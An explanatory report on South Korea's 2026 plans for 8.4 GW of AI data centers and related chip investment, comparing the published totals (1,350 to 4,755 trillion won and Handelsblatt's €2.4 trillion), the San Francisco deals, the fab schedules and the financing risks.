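# South Korea's 8.4-gigawatt AI data center target and €2.4 trillion investment plan of 2026

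## What South Korea announced in June and July 2026

On 29 June 2026 the South Korean government and the country's largest companies presented three investment programmes under the name "mega-projects". One covers semiconductors, and another covers "physical AI", the government's term for AI that acts through robots, vehicles and factory machines. The third covers AI data centers, for which the government set a target of 8.4 gigawatts (GW) in a first phase to 2029 and another 10 GW by 2035. A gigawatt is one billion watts, about what half a million boiling electric kettles draw. On 24 July President Lee Jae Myung took the plans to a summit in San Francisco, where Korean and US technology companies announced agreements to supply chips and build data centers together.

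South Korea matters to the AI industry because it makes memory chips. AI processors sit idle unless memory delivers data to them fast enough, and Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix together make about two-thirds of the world's memory chips, according to *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants*, by Tong-Hyung Kim of the Associated Press (2026). Both companies also make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside an AI processor. The country's data center industry is much less developed. No AI data center of one gigawatt or more was under construction there when the government announced its target. Telecompaper's *GS begins construction of 1.2 GW AI data centre in South Korea* describes a site that GS Group started building in November as the first.

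The government named SK Group, GS Group and Naver as the three builders for the first phase. SK Group, the country's second-largest conglomerate, has more than 175 affiliates, including SK Hynix and the phone operator SK Telecom, which handles much of the group's data center business. GS Group works in energy, petrochemicals, retail and construction. Naver runs the country's internet portal and already has a data center in Sejong, south of Seoul. Samsung is involved mainly through chips, though it also plans data centers for its own use, and the carmaker Hyundai Motor Group is involved through robots.

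### The briefing of 29 June

Three weeks earlier, on 8 June, President Lee had said he would soon unveil a large investment project (Herald Business, 2026). He was speaking at a live televised press conference marking his first year in office, held at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office in Seoul.

He opened by arguing that the United States and China were already competing over AI and that "speed alone is the path to survival", as translated by Moon (2026) in *Lee vows to complete 'Korean-style AI industrial revolution' led by regions*. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, agreed. He said demand for chips was rising faster than expected, so Samsung had brought forward its building schedule at Yongin, near Seoul, and was considering the southwestern city of Gwangju for new plants. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, gave data centers as much emphasis as chips. He called them "AI factories"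 that produce intelligence rather than store data, and he wanted Korea to export that intelligence instead of only consuming it. The order of speakers comes from Bizhankook's *Government Provides Infrastructure, Samsung and SK Provide Investment*, whose title fairly summarizes the arrangement.

Four ministers then set out the government's side of it:

- Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan assigned each region a part in the chip industry, with packaging in the center of the country and materials and equipment in the southeast.
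- Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon presented the data center target and the plans for physical AI, and called the next three years the "golden time" to take the lead in robots.
- Climate and Energy Minister Kim Sung-whan promised electricity and water on time, along with a special electricity tariff for AI data centers.
- Land Minister Kim Yun-duk proposed new industrial towns with housing and schools, where companies would have more say over the site.

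Kwak Noh-jung, who heads SK Hynix, asked the government for a broader semiconductor law and better living conditions around provincial plants. Samsung's vice chairman, Jun Young-hyun, asked for quick permits and reliable power and water. Only the state can deliver these things, and President Lee responded by promising a dedicated office inside Cheong Wa Dae to push permits through. Foley's *Seoul Bets Big* (2026), a law firm's briefing for foreign companies, likewise describes the plan as "not a conventional subsidy program". The state does offer tax breaks and research money, but its main contribution is to remove obstacles for the companies.

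The government wants Korea to become an irreplaceable supplier to the world's AI industry, and it wants the growth to happen outside the Seoul region, where most of the chip industry is now. President Lee argued that these aims are compatible because the existing chip sites at Yongin and Pyeongtaek are running short of power and water, while the southwest has land, water and renewable energy to spare. The southwest has also long lagged in economic development, and it is a stronghold of his Democratic Party.

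Conservative lawmakers objected that companies, not the government, should choose where factories go. They also doubted that the southwest has the power, water and skilled workers for advanced chip plants, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't unveils power, infrastructure plans to back megaprojects* (2026). President Lee replied that the companies did make the decisions, and that the government's job was to make the region so attractive that they would choose it for profit. His reply addresses the first objection better than the doubts about power and water, which depend on what the state manages to build. The dispute was mostly about chip plants, but it also applies to the data centers, which the government also wants to place outside the capital region.

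The cost differed between reports of the day's announcements. In the government's English account, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*, Theresia (2026) put the three projects at 1,558 trillion won, while Yang (2026) gave a figure of nearly 5,000 trillion won in *South Korea unveils massive tech projects*.

### The San Francisco summit of 24 July

President Lee stopped in San Francisco on his way to Brazil, Chile and Argentina. Before the summit he met separately with the heads of four US companies, Cherney and Yang (2026) reported for Reuters. They were Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, Hock Tan of the chip company Broadcom, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. All four then joined the chairmen of Samsung, SK and Hyundai and the founder of Naver at the Midway, a cultural complex in the city. More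 than 230 people attended, according to the government's account, *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* (Nguyen, 2026).

In *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, President Lee (2026) set out four aims. Korea would be an "irreplaceable pillar" of the global AI supply chain, with its memory chips as the foundation. It would adopt AI faster than any other country, so that foreign companies could test their products there. It would help other countries, including developing ones, build their own AI markets. And it would keep AI "human-centered" and spread the gains through society. The declaration, a speech about national purpose, puts the June investment plan at about 4,700 trillion won, but it gives no figure in gigawatts and does not commit any company to anything.

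Bae announced the 8.4 GW target, and a further 10 GW by 2035, on 29 June, so the target did not result from the summit. Both figures appear in a Yonhap story from that day, APP's *Science ministry vows quadrillion-won investment in AI data centers*. News reports repeated the 8.4 GW target in late July, when Handelsblatt, a German business daily, also put planned spending by government and industry at about €2.4 trillion by 2035. On 29 July the government launched an alliance for AI data centers, and Money Today's *Government launches AIDC Alliance… 18.4GW AI data center push gains momentum* (2026) gave the combined total of the two phases in its headline.

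In San Francisco, Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, announced chip supply and manufacturing partnerships worth $950 billion over five years, and joint investment in data centers with a combined capacity of about 5 GW. He said the visit was meant to show that the June projects were a joint undertaking with US technology companies, according to The Korea Herald's *San Francisco visit turns Lee’s three flagship megaprojects into global investment*. This suggests that the 5 GW announcement brings investors and customers to capacity Korea had already planned, so adding it to the 8.4 GW would probably count the same data centers twice.

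Kim Yong-beom said Amodei told the president that "regulatory approvals are key" and asked for them to be granted quickly, much as Samsung's vice chairman had in June.

### What an AI data center contains, and how to measure one

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that customers use over a network. In an AI data center, graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips do most of the computing by performing huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Each GPU has its own high-bandwidth memory. Servers hold the GPUs, and fast network links connect thousands of servers so that they can work together on one AI model. Transformers and switchgear bring in electricity from the grid, batteries or generators cover interruptions, and a cooling system removes the heat, since chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

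The Korean government hopes to foster domestic suppliers for many of these parts. Moon-suk Bae (2026) of Herald Business reports in *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions* that the government's plan includes support for Korean AI chips and Korean power and cooling equipment. The chips are meant for "inference", which is running a finished AI model for its users and is separate from training a new one. The large partnerships announced in San Francisco rely on Nvidia's processors.

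Builders measure such sites in gigawatts because electricity limits how many chips a site can run. The San Francisco figures of five gigawatts for roughly 2 million GPUs come to about 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, presumably including its share of the cooling and other equipment. That is a little more than a kettle running continuously. The ratio changes from one generation of chips to the next, so a target in gigawatts does not determine how much computing the country will get.

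Gigawatts measure the power a site can draw at any one moment, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the electricity it uses over time. One terawatt-hour is one gigawatt delivered for 1,000 hours, so a one-gigawatt site running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 TWh. Real sites use less because some machines are idle or under repair at any time. The load factor is a site's average power use as a share of its maximum. At a load factor of 80%, the same site would use about 7 TWh a year.

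### Targets, pledges, letters of intent and contracts

Reports on the Korean plans often list very different kinds of promise together. The government's English account, published on 30 June, even says that companies have "collectively invested" 550 trillion won in data centers, although at that point they had only promised to invest it.

The 8.4 GW figure is a government target for data centers that private companies are to build, and the announcement alone does not oblige them to do so. The timing is also imprecise. Bae spoke of building 8.4 GW by 2029, while according to a Reuters summary, the government aims for construction to begin by the first half of 2028. Both can be true, but a site started in 2028 would have at most two years to be ready by the end of 2029.

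A company pledge is better evidence than a target because it comes from the business that would spend the money, but the company can usually change its mind. SK Hynix, for example, said it would invest in the southwest in stages, depending on market demand and board approval. SK Telecom said in a regulatory filing that it was considering how to fund its data centers, with global technology companies and overseas investors among the possible sources. So at the time of the June briefing, a large part of the first phase was still unfunded.

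SK Group and Nvidia signed letters of intent in San Francisco for a partnership that they valued at more than $500 billion, according to NVIDIA (2026). A letter of intent, much like a memorandum of understanding, describes a deal that the parties plan to make but usually does not bind them to complete it. The partnership includes a data center project of up to 2 GW for SK Telecom. Cherney and Yang wrote that this data center was due online in 2027, but according to the companies' release, they plan to open only the first "AI factory" of the project that year. The release also includes a notice that nobody should base any "contract, commitment, or investment decision" on it. Naver's deal is at a similar stage. In a separate release, NVIDIA (2026) called the enlargement of Naver's Sejong site a "proposed expansion".

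Reports differ on whether Samsung's $200 billion chip deal with Broadcom is a binding contract. The Korea Herald reported that the companies had signed a memorandum of understanding, while the Bloomberg reporter Hooyeon Kim (2026), in *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom*, called the deal a contract. Kim Yong-beom described the chip deals as "advance contracts" at the briefing where he announced the memorandum. Unless the companies publish the terms, "memorandum of understanding" is the safer label. Kim Yong-beom also said "This is not an investment" and described the deals as promises to buy chips.

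Construction is the strongest evidence, and by early December 2026 it had begun at one gigawatt-scale site. GS Group broke ground at Donghae, on the east coast, on 28 November, with President Lee in attendance. The first half of the campus, 1.2 GW, is due to begin operating in 2029, according to the Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026).

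## How the 2.4 trillion euros add up

Published totals for the Korean plans range from 1,350 trillion won to nearly 5,000 trillion, although nearly all of them come from the briefing of 29 June. They differ mainly in scope. The smaller totals cover what companies would build outside the Seoul region. The larger ones add a second phase of data centers and all of Samsung and SK Group's planned spending on their existing chip sites near the capital.

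On the day of the briefing 1,000 trillion won was worth about €569 billion, according to trend.at's *Südkorea will Milliarden in Chips und KI stecken* (2026), which works out at 1,757 won to the euro. At that rate the main totals compare as follows. ("Fabs" are factories that make computer chips on silicon wafers.)

| Total | What it includes | Period | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,350 trillion won (€0.77 trillion) | Four fabs in the southwest (800) and the first phase of AI data centers (550) | Data centers to 2029; no end date for the fabs | Samsung, SK Group, GS Group and Naver |
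| 1,558 trillion won (€0.89 trillion), the government's total | The same fabs and data centers, plus 208 trillion won without a breakdown | No common end date | Mainly companies |
| 4,755 trillion won (€2.7 trillion), or "about 4,700 trillion" in President Lee's San Francisco speech | Everything Samsung and SK Group announced, including their chip sites near Seoul | SK's fabs at Yongin to 2033 and its data centers to 2035; no end date for the rest | Samsung and SK Group |
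| €2.4 trillion (about 4,200 trillion won), reported by Handelsblatt | Planned spending by government and industry, without a known breakdown | To 2035 | Government and industry |

### From 1,350 trillion won to 4,755 trillion

The 1,350 trillion won total is the sum of the two largest items in the government's presentation. Samsung and SK Hynix would invest 800 trillion won in the southwestern fabs, Kim of the Associated Press reported. SK, GS and Naver would invest around 550 trillion won in the first phase of data centers, according to Reuters. TechSpot converted the total to about $880 billion and described it as company investment that the government is coordinating.

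The government's own total of 1,558 trillion won is harder to break down. In the official account, Theresia gives figures only for the southwestern fabs and the data centers. Bae of Herald Business rounds the total to 1,500 trillion won and describes it as investment outside Greater Seoul. Bae also lists 81 trillion won for high-bandwidth memory plants in Chungcheong, in central South Korea. If the government's total includes those plants, 127 trillion won remains unexplained. Robots and other physical AI projects may make up part of it, but neither Theresia nor Bae gives a figure for them.

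With the Chungcheong plants, chip investment outside the capital region comes to 881 trillion won. This is probably the source of the figure in *Korea taps Samsung, SK Hynix in $576 billion AI-chip drive* (Lee, Jin and Kim, 2026), a Reuters story that reported more than $576 billion of chip investment, since 881 trillion won was worth nearly that much at the time. A month later, *Samsung Elec, SK Group seal $950b deals*, a Reuters story carried by DealStreetAsia, gave the same $576 billion for all three mega-projects, which is too low because it leaves out the data centers.

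The largest total comes from the companies. Samsung announced 2,655 trillion won and SK Group 2,100 trillion, which together make the 4,755 trillion that Yicai's *超4755万亿韩元！韩国押注争夺AI产业主导权，全球AI基建竞赛将升级* (2026) reported on the day of the briefing. Yicai and Financial News' *A staggering 4,700 trillion won* (2026) both break the two pledges down, and the parts add up:

- **Samsung:** 2,030 trillion won for its existing chip clusters, including Pyeongtaek and Yongin; 425 trillion for the southwest, of which 400 trillion is for new fabs in Gwangju; 140 trillion for Chungcheong; and 60 trillion for the southeast.
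- **SK Group:** 600 trillion won for the Yongin fabs, 100 trillion for Cheongju, 400 trillion for the southwestern fabs, and 1,000 trillion for 15 GW of SK Telecom data centers.

President Lee's "about 4,700 trillion won" is almost certainly this sum rounded down, since Financial News gave the same figure for the same two companies. The "nearly 5,000 trillion" that Yang reported looks like the sum rounded up.

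The presidential office published a total of 1,558 trillion won in June and about 4,700 trillion in July for what was supposedly one plan. Most of the difference is money for chip sites near Seoul, where Samsung plans to spend 2,030 trillion and SK 600 trillion, or 2,630 trillion together. Another 450 trillion arises because SK's 1,000 trillion for data centers runs to 2035, while the government's 550 trillion stops in 2029. These two items explain all but 117 trillion of the 3,197 trillion won difference. The totals cannot be matched exactly because the July company total leaves out GS and Naver, which the government's June total includes.

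The 550 trillion won and the 1,000 trillion won for data centers also overlap. Reuters reported that the investments would "swell to" more than 1,000 trillion won by around 2035, so the larger sum includes the 550 trillion won for the first phase.

Samsung's money is not all for AI either. Its pledge includes a smartphone plant in Gumi, a shipbuilding base in Geoje, and 67 trillion won for a display factory in Asan, mainly for phone screens. Argus Media's *S Korea's Samsung, SK unveil $2.3 trillion chip plans* (2026) nevertheless treats the whole 2,655 trillion won as chip investment and adds it to SK Hynix's 1,100 trillion. Argus also converted at about 1,640 won to the dollar, while the Associated Press used about 1,540 on the same day, which changes the dollar totals by about 6%.

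The state's identifiable share is tiny. The industry minister promised 30 trillion won over 15 years (2 trillion a year) to support the chip industry, less than 1% of what Samsung and SK announced. The city of Gwangju and South Jeolla province want to invest between 5 and 20 trillion won of their own, according to trend.at. More could come from a fund that the government plans to fill with extra tax revenue from the chip boom, partly to finance major industrial projects (Connor, 2026, *South Korea plans future fund fueled by chip boom*). According to Reuters, the 550 trillion won is to come from SK, GS and Naver, though some reports make the state look like the main investor. Bae, for example, wrote that the government "will invest" the money in partnership with the three companies.

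### The gap in the Handelsblatt figure

At the June exchange rate, the Samsung and SK pledges come to €2.7 trillion. Handelsblatt's figure of €2.4 trillion is about 4,200 trillion won, which is roughly 540 trillion won less than the pledges, and the gap is unexplained.

State spending does not explain the gap, and the exchange rate probably does not either. Handelsblatt described spending by government and industry, but adding state money to the company pledges would make the gap wider. The won rose by about 5% against the dollar between the June briefing and the San Francisco summit, so unless the euro rose as fast, the Korean pledges were worth more in euros by late July.

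The Korea Times' *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (2026), a Yonhap news agency report, gives a closer total for the three mega-projects of "over 4,000 trillion won ($2.73 trillion)". It does not break that total down, and there is no evidence that Handelsblatt used the figure.

The amount is in the right range for the company pledges, but the label "€2.4 trillion by 2035" wrongly suggests that all of it is new money with a deadline. A good part of it was already in older plans, and most of it has no deadline.

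### Older plans inside the new total

More than half of the 4,755 trillion won is for the existing chip sites near Seoul, where the government has announced investment several times before. In March 2023 it presented a 300 trillion won chip cluster for the capital region, according to the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, and Transport's *300 trillion won, creating the world’s largest ‘high-tech system semiconductor cluster’* (2023). By January 2024 the plan was about $470 billion over 23 years in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, according to DW's *South Korea invests big in becoming a global chip leader* (2024). In December 2025 the government spoke of more than 700 trillion won by 2047 for ten new fabs, according to Financial News' *Leap to Become World’s No. 2 in Semiconductors* (2025).

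These look like successive versions of one plan. All three were announced as the world's largest chip cluster, and the 23-year period announced in 2024 also ends in 2047. Adding them together, or to the June total, would count the same fabs two or three times. Neither the government nor the companies have said how much of the 700 trillion won is included in the 2,630 trillion planned near Seoul. If all of it is, about 4,050 trillion won of the June total is new.

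Samsung's previous pledge also overlaps. In November 2025 the group promised 450 trillion won over five years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung to Invest 450 Trillion Won in Korea Over 5 Years*. Part of that money was for a fifth production line at Pyeongtaek, which is due to open in 2028 and is at one of the sites in the June plan. The pledge also covered a Samsung SDS data center in South Jeolla and mentioned next-generation batteries, probably in Ulsan, and chip packaging materials in Busan. All of these are also on Samsung's June list. Subtracting the 450 trillion would still be wrong, because it includes research and development, which the published breakdown of the June pledge does not list separately.

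The clearest change at SK Hynix's Yongin site is the schedule. The company now intends to finish the fourth fab in 2033 instead of 2045. If the whole 600 trillion won is still to be spent, average spending rises from about 30 trillion won a year to about 80 trillion. Builders, equipment suppliers and power companies have to keep up with the faster schedule, but the earlier date does not by itself increase the total.

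The southwestern fabs are the part of the plan most likely to be new. As late as December 2025, the government's plan for Gwangju included advanced packaging, the stage at which finished chips are assembled and connected, but no memory fabs. The older chip plans did not include SK Telecom's 15 GW of data centers either. Together the fabs and data centers come to 1,800 trillion won, or about €1 trillion. This is a more cautious estimate of the new money than €2.4 trillion, though it leaves out any new spending by Samsung and SK at their older sites.

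### How much would be spent by 2035

SK's data centers are the only large item in the company pledges with an end date of 2035. SK Hynix's Yongin fabs are due in 2033. The two together account for 1,600 trillion won, about a third of the 4,755 trillion.

Argus, Yicai and Financial News give no overall end date for Samsung's 2,655 trillion won. Yicai reports that the government wants fabs planned for the mid-to-late 2040s to be ready in the mid-2030s. Much of Samsung's spending near Seoul could then fall within the period, but this is a government target, and Samsung has not given it as a deadline for its spending. SK Hynix's 400 trillion won for the southwest has no end date either. The state would take until about 2041 to spend its 30 trillion won on the chip industry.

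SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, also said that the group would invest an average of more than 100 trillion won a year in Korea over the next ten years, which is hard to reconcile with its total of 2,100 trillion won. At 100 trillion a year, SK would invest 1,000 trillion in that time, less than half the total. "More than" allows for a higher average, but SK would have to invest about 210 trillion won a year to reach the total in ten years, or keep investing well past 2036.

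If Samsung and SK nevertheless spent everything in ten years, they would invest an average of about 475 trillion won a year, two-thirds of the government's annual budget of about 728 trillion. The Thai newspaper Thairath put the southwestern fabs and the data centers to 2035 at nearly $1.2 trillion, or almost two-thirds of South Korea's gross domestic product (GDP). That implies a GDP of roughly $1.8 trillion, or 2,800 trillion won at the June exchange rate, so the two business groups would be investing about a sixth of GDP each year.

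It would also be a large jump from the companies' plans of a few months earlier. Samsung's November pledge came to 90 trillion won a year, including research. Its June pledge, spread over ten years, would be about 265 trillion a year, almost three times as much. SK Hynix would need 110 trillion won a year for its chip plants. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 52.6 trillion won, according to Yicai, so the plants would take about half its revenue even if every quarter were as good. That quarter was exceptional, with sales almost three times those of a year before.

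The first phase of data centers has a much tighter deadline. Spending 550 trillion won between the middle of 2026 and the end of 2029 works out to nearly 160 trillion a year, or between 5% and 6% of GDP. If construction doesn't start until 2028, most of that spending would have to happen in about two years.

The 4,755 trillion won is therefore more a total of what two groups would like to build than a ten-year budget. The companies could reach the full amount by 2035 only if the memory boom continued at roughly its current strength, and SK Hynix, at least, has kept the option to slow down if it doesn't.

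### Why the $950 billion does not belong in the sum

Most of the $950 billion announced in San Francisco is money that Korean companies hope to earn. SK Group's agreements make up $750 billion of it, and Samsung's memorandum with Broadcom, worth up to $200 billion, accounts for the rest.

Broadcom designs AI processors for large cloud companies. Samsung would supply it with high-bandwidth memory and manufacture chips for it through 2030, according to Nam and Lee (2026) in *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms*. The letter of intent with Nvidia accounts for more than $500 billion of SK's share, leaving up to $250 billion without a published breakdown. That remainder may include SK Hynix's agreement with Microsoft to pursue a long-term supply of server memory, but Nam and Lee give no value for it.

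*South Korea unveils nearly $1tr in AI initiatives at San Francisco event* (MLex, 2026) summarizes a statement from the presidential office that mostly concerns purchases of Korean memory by Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft. *South Korea secures nearly $1tr in AI partnerships* (Yoo, 2026) also refers to "potential sales". In the government's account of the summit, Nguyen calls the $950 billion a semiconductor partnership and mentions cooperation on data centers and physical AI separately.

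Adding these sales to the investment plans would mix income with spending and count some of the same chips more than once. SK Hynix's spending on a fab is part of the investment total. The company sells memory from that fab to Nvidia, and the sale is part of the $950 billion. Nvidia combines the memory with a processor and sells the resulting product to SK Telecom, whose payment is also part of the investment total, under data centers. That payment covers the price of the memory, which helps pay for the fab.

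The Nvidia agreement is a partial exception because it includes some investment. Nam and Lee say it ranges from memory supplies to data centers, including SK Telecom's 2 GW site, while Yoo counts the whole $500 billion as planned memory sales. Even if Nam and Lee are right, the agreement probably adds nothing to the total, because SK Telecom had already promised 15 GW of data centers in June.

Naver's $10 billion agreement for its Sejong data center is also an investment, but it is not part of the $950 billion. Nvidia plans to invest $1 billion, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield has signed a nonbinding agreement to provide up to $9 billion in loans or other funding. This money would presumably cover part of the first phase's 550 trillion won.

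The mistake is easier to make because two unrelated sums are almost the same. At the late-July exchange rate, $950 billion was about 1,375 trillion won, the amount given in Hyun-ah Kim's *“Another bottle of beer?” Jensen Huang’s joke* (Edaily, 2026). The sum for the southwestern fabs and first-phase data centers is 1,350 trillion won.

The San Francisco deals affect whether the companies can afford their plans. SK's $750 billion in deals would average $150 billion a year over five years, close to the $145 billion or so that SK Hynix would take in annually if every quarter matched its first quarter of 2026. The deals would keep its sales near their present record level until about 2031, if the customers turn their letters and memorandums into orders.

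## The chip plants and robots that take most of the money

About three-quarters of the 4,755 trillion won that Samsung and SK Group have pledged would go into making and packaging chips, especially memory chips. The two main kinds of memory are DRAM and NAND flash. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips. NAND flash is slower than DRAM but keeps its contents without power, so data centers use it for storage.

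| Place | Company | Trillion won | What the company would build | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyeongtaek and Yongin | Samsung | 2,030 | More fabs at its main base and a new complex at Yongin | Yongin complex complete in 2040 |
| Yongin (separate site) | SK Hynix | 600 | Four fabs | 2033 |
| Cheongju | SK Hynix | 100 | A NAND fab and HBM packaging | No date given |
| Cheonan and Onyang | Samsung | 56 | HBM packaging | No date given |
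| Gwangju | Samsung and SK Hynix | 800 | Four memory fabs, two each | First two at the end of 2029 |

### Faster building at the older sites

Samsung runs four fabs at Pyeongtaek and is building a fifth, P5, according to *전남광주시, 삼성 평택 두 번째 방문…전력·용수가 호남 반도체 변수* (권, 2026). Caixin Global reported that Samsung now plans to build P5's phases at the same time instead of one after another, which would finish the fab three to four years early. It can do this because Pyeongtaek already has power lines, water pipes, roads and suppliers. Samsung's Yongin complex still needs all of these, and the state has to buy out the landowners first. Caixin gives 2040 as the completion date for Yongin, seven years sooner than previously planned but five years after the 2035 date attached to the €2.4 trillion plan.

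According to Reuters, Samsung said in a regulatory filing that it would invest 2,450 trillion won in Korea between 2026 and 2040, or about 163 trillion a year. Most accounts of the pledge omit the end date. The filing assigns 2,100 trillion to chip clusters, slightly more than the 2,030 trillion in the table. The remaining 350 trillion is less than the 400 trillion that Samsung pledged for Gwangju, so the two breakdowns must divide the money differently.

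SK Hynix expects to open the clean room of its first Yongin fab in early 2027. A clean room is the dust-free hall that houses the chipmaking machines, which a company can install after the building is finished, as orders require. At Cheongju, SK Hynix plans to bring a newer plant, M15X, to full capacity by the end of 2026, mainly to make HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory.

The government wants the sites around Seoul to double their memory production capacity within five years, or about 15% growth a year. SK Hynix expects demand to grow faster than that in 2027, by around 25% for DRAM and a little under 20% for NAND, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's October call with analysts. If demand kept growing at those rates, doubling capacity would not be enough to cause a glut.

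The comparison is rough because chipmakers usually measure capacity in silicon wafers, while forecasters measure demand in bits of data. Each generation of chips fits more bits on a wafer, so output can grow faster than the number of wafers. SK Hynix told the analysts that this gain is shrinking and that HBM takes more production resources than ordinary memory.

### Packaging high-bandwidth memory

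HBM needs a packaging plant as well as a fab. In the fab, machines etch thousands of vertical holes through each DRAM chip and fill them with metal. The packaging plant then grinds the wafers thinner than a human hair, cuts out the chips and stacks them, often eight or twelve high, on a base chip that exchanges data with the processor. Tiny metal joints connect each layer to the next, and a filling material holds the stack together and helps carry off heat. Another plant then mounts the finished stack beside the AI processor.

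One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If 99% of layers bonded correctly, about 89% of twelve-layer stacks would work, compared with 92% of eight-layer ones. Some customers are now considering eight layers instead of twelve because memory is scarce, and shorter stacks let them equip more processors with the same number of memory chips.

Samsung accounts for 56 trillion of the 81 trillion won planned for packaging in Chungcheong, to be spent in Cheonan and Onyang, which leaves 25 trillion for SK Hynix. That 25 trillion is presumably part of the 100 trillion won SK Hynix plans to spend in Cheongju, also in Chungcheong, where Financial News reported plans for both packaging and a NAND fab.

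Samsung broke ground on three projects in the central region on 12 November, with a ceremony at its Onyang campus, according to 안 (2026), in *[지방시대 新성장엔진]〈3〉중부 '착공', 서남 '부지'…메가프로젝트 이행 속도 갈린다*. Packaging construction began less than five months after the June briefing. Samsung was expanding a campus it already owned, an advantage the companies do not have in Gwangju.

### How the companies pay for fabs

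The money comes mainly from selling chips. Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, nearly all of the company's 107.4 trillion (Xinhua, *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand*, 2026). SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on sales of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80% (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026).

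Together that is about 190 trillion won in three months, compared with roughly 18 trillion a year earlier. At that rate, the two companies would need nineteen quarters to bring in as much as they have pledged for chips, before taxes and dividends. SK Hynix's plans also look more affordable than they did in the spring. Building its chip plants in ten years would cost 110 trillion won a year, which is now about a quarter of its revenue instead of half.

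Actual spending is still well below the pledges. Samsung plans to invest 84.4 trillion won in 2026, including 76.8 trillion for chips, but has said the amount may change with the market (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 올해 시설투자 84.4조원…91% 반도체 투입*). It spent 47.5 trillion on chips the year before (Samsung, 2026, *FY 2025 CAPEX Results*). SK Hynix expects to spend in the high 40 trillions this year and has said its spending will rise sharply in 2027. To meet their pledges, both companies would have to roughly double their current annual investment. Samsung would need a slightly larger increase because its current spending includes factories abroad.

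For now, both companies plan to return more money to shareholders than they invest. SK Hynix intends to return about 100 trillion won for 2026 through dividends and share buybacks, twice its investment budget. In August, Samsung expected to return 90 to 110 trillion won (Lee, 2026, *Samsung Electronics plans record shareholder return of up to $79.6 bil*). The companies have enough cash for this year's construction, but sites, buildings and machines take time to prepare, and shareholders also want a share of the boom.

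SK Hynix also raised money on the stock market by listing on the Nasdaq in New York on 10 July. It listed American depositary receipts, which are certificates that represent shares in a foreign company and trade in dollars. The listing and the sale of part of its stake in the Japanese memory maker Kioxia helped raise its cash to 88 trillion won, according to The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion*. 杨 (2026) reports in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* that the company had 114.5 trillion won in cash and 15.8 trillion in debt by the end of September.

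Long-term supply deals make future income more certain. Memory makers have traditionally sold much of their output at prices that change every few months. SK Hynix has now signed agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years. The customers commit to buying set amounts at prices that move within an agreed range, and they pay deposits, which they presumably lose if they back out. The agreements cover more than half of SK Hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Counting orders still under negotiation, the company considers its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029.

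The state's 30 trillion won over 15 years contributes almost nothing to building the fabs. Bizhankook describes it as research and development money for next-generation chips.

### What a fall in memory prices would do

Memory prices have a long history of booms and slumps. A fab takes years to plan and build, so supply cannot rise quickly when prices do. The large makers all tend to expand when prices are high, and their new fabs then open at about the same time. Most of a fab's costs are fixed, so owners keep producing even when prices fall, which pushes prices down further.

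Much of the present boom comes from higher prices. SK Hynix's revenue more than quadrupled between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, faster than any chipmaker can expand its factories. Its average DRAM price rose by about 30% in the second quarter alone.

SK Hynix's accounts give a rough idea of how far chip prices could fall before it could no longer afford its new fabs. Its costs were about 21 trillion won in the third quarter. If prices halved while sales volumes and costs stayed the same, it would earn about 124 trillion won a year before tax, just enough to cover the 110 trillion for its plants. If prices fell by two-thirds, it would earn about 54 trillion, half of what it needs. Even after a fall that large, its quarterly revenue would be higher than in the third quarter of 2025.

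When analysts asked about this in July, the company said it would expand "flexibly, based on confirmed demand" and called the risk of oversupply "limited". When asked in October, it argued that more fabs do not automatically mean more supply, because advanced memory is harder to make, and said customers wanted more than twice as much as it could deliver. It expects the shortage to last through 2030. Samsung also expects demand to far exceed supply in 2027.

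The supply agreements are the best of these arguments, since customers who have paid deposits are less likely to cancel. Orders without deposits are weaker evidence of demand, because buyers who fear a shortage often ask for more than they need. But the signed agreements leave up to half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028 uncovered, and they end too early for the southwestern fabs. A five-year agreement signed in 2026 runs out in 2031, about a year after the first of those fabs should start production, and SK Hynix's own forecast of a shortage extends only to 2030.

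SK Hynix's condition that spending in the southwest depend on market demand and board approval also protects the company. In a slump, it could stop after one fab or delay the machines for the second. The government has less freedom because it has to prepare the land, water and power before the fabs open. If the companies invested less, the state would have a site built for four fabs and fewer customers to pay for it.

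### The airport in Gwangju

A week after the briefing, the presidential office announced that the four southwestern fabs would be built on the site of Gwangju Airport, which civilian airlines share with an air force training base. Kang Hoon-sik, the president's chief of staff, said the site was chosen because it covers 8.3 square kilometers, belongs to the state, is already level, and is close to the city center and a high-speed rail station (Lee, 2026, *Gwangju Airport site chosen for southwestern chip hub*).

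The air force has to leave its Gwangju base first. Under the government's plan, it would temporarily spread the base's functions among other bases by mid-2028 and move to a new one in Muan, farther southwest, at the end of 2032. Defense researchers at a National Assembly seminar in September doubted that the other bases could take over all of Gwangju's functions without weakening air defense, according to 권 (2026), *삼성·SK 호남 반도체…광주 군공항 '이전비용·한미협의·작전공백' 변수*.

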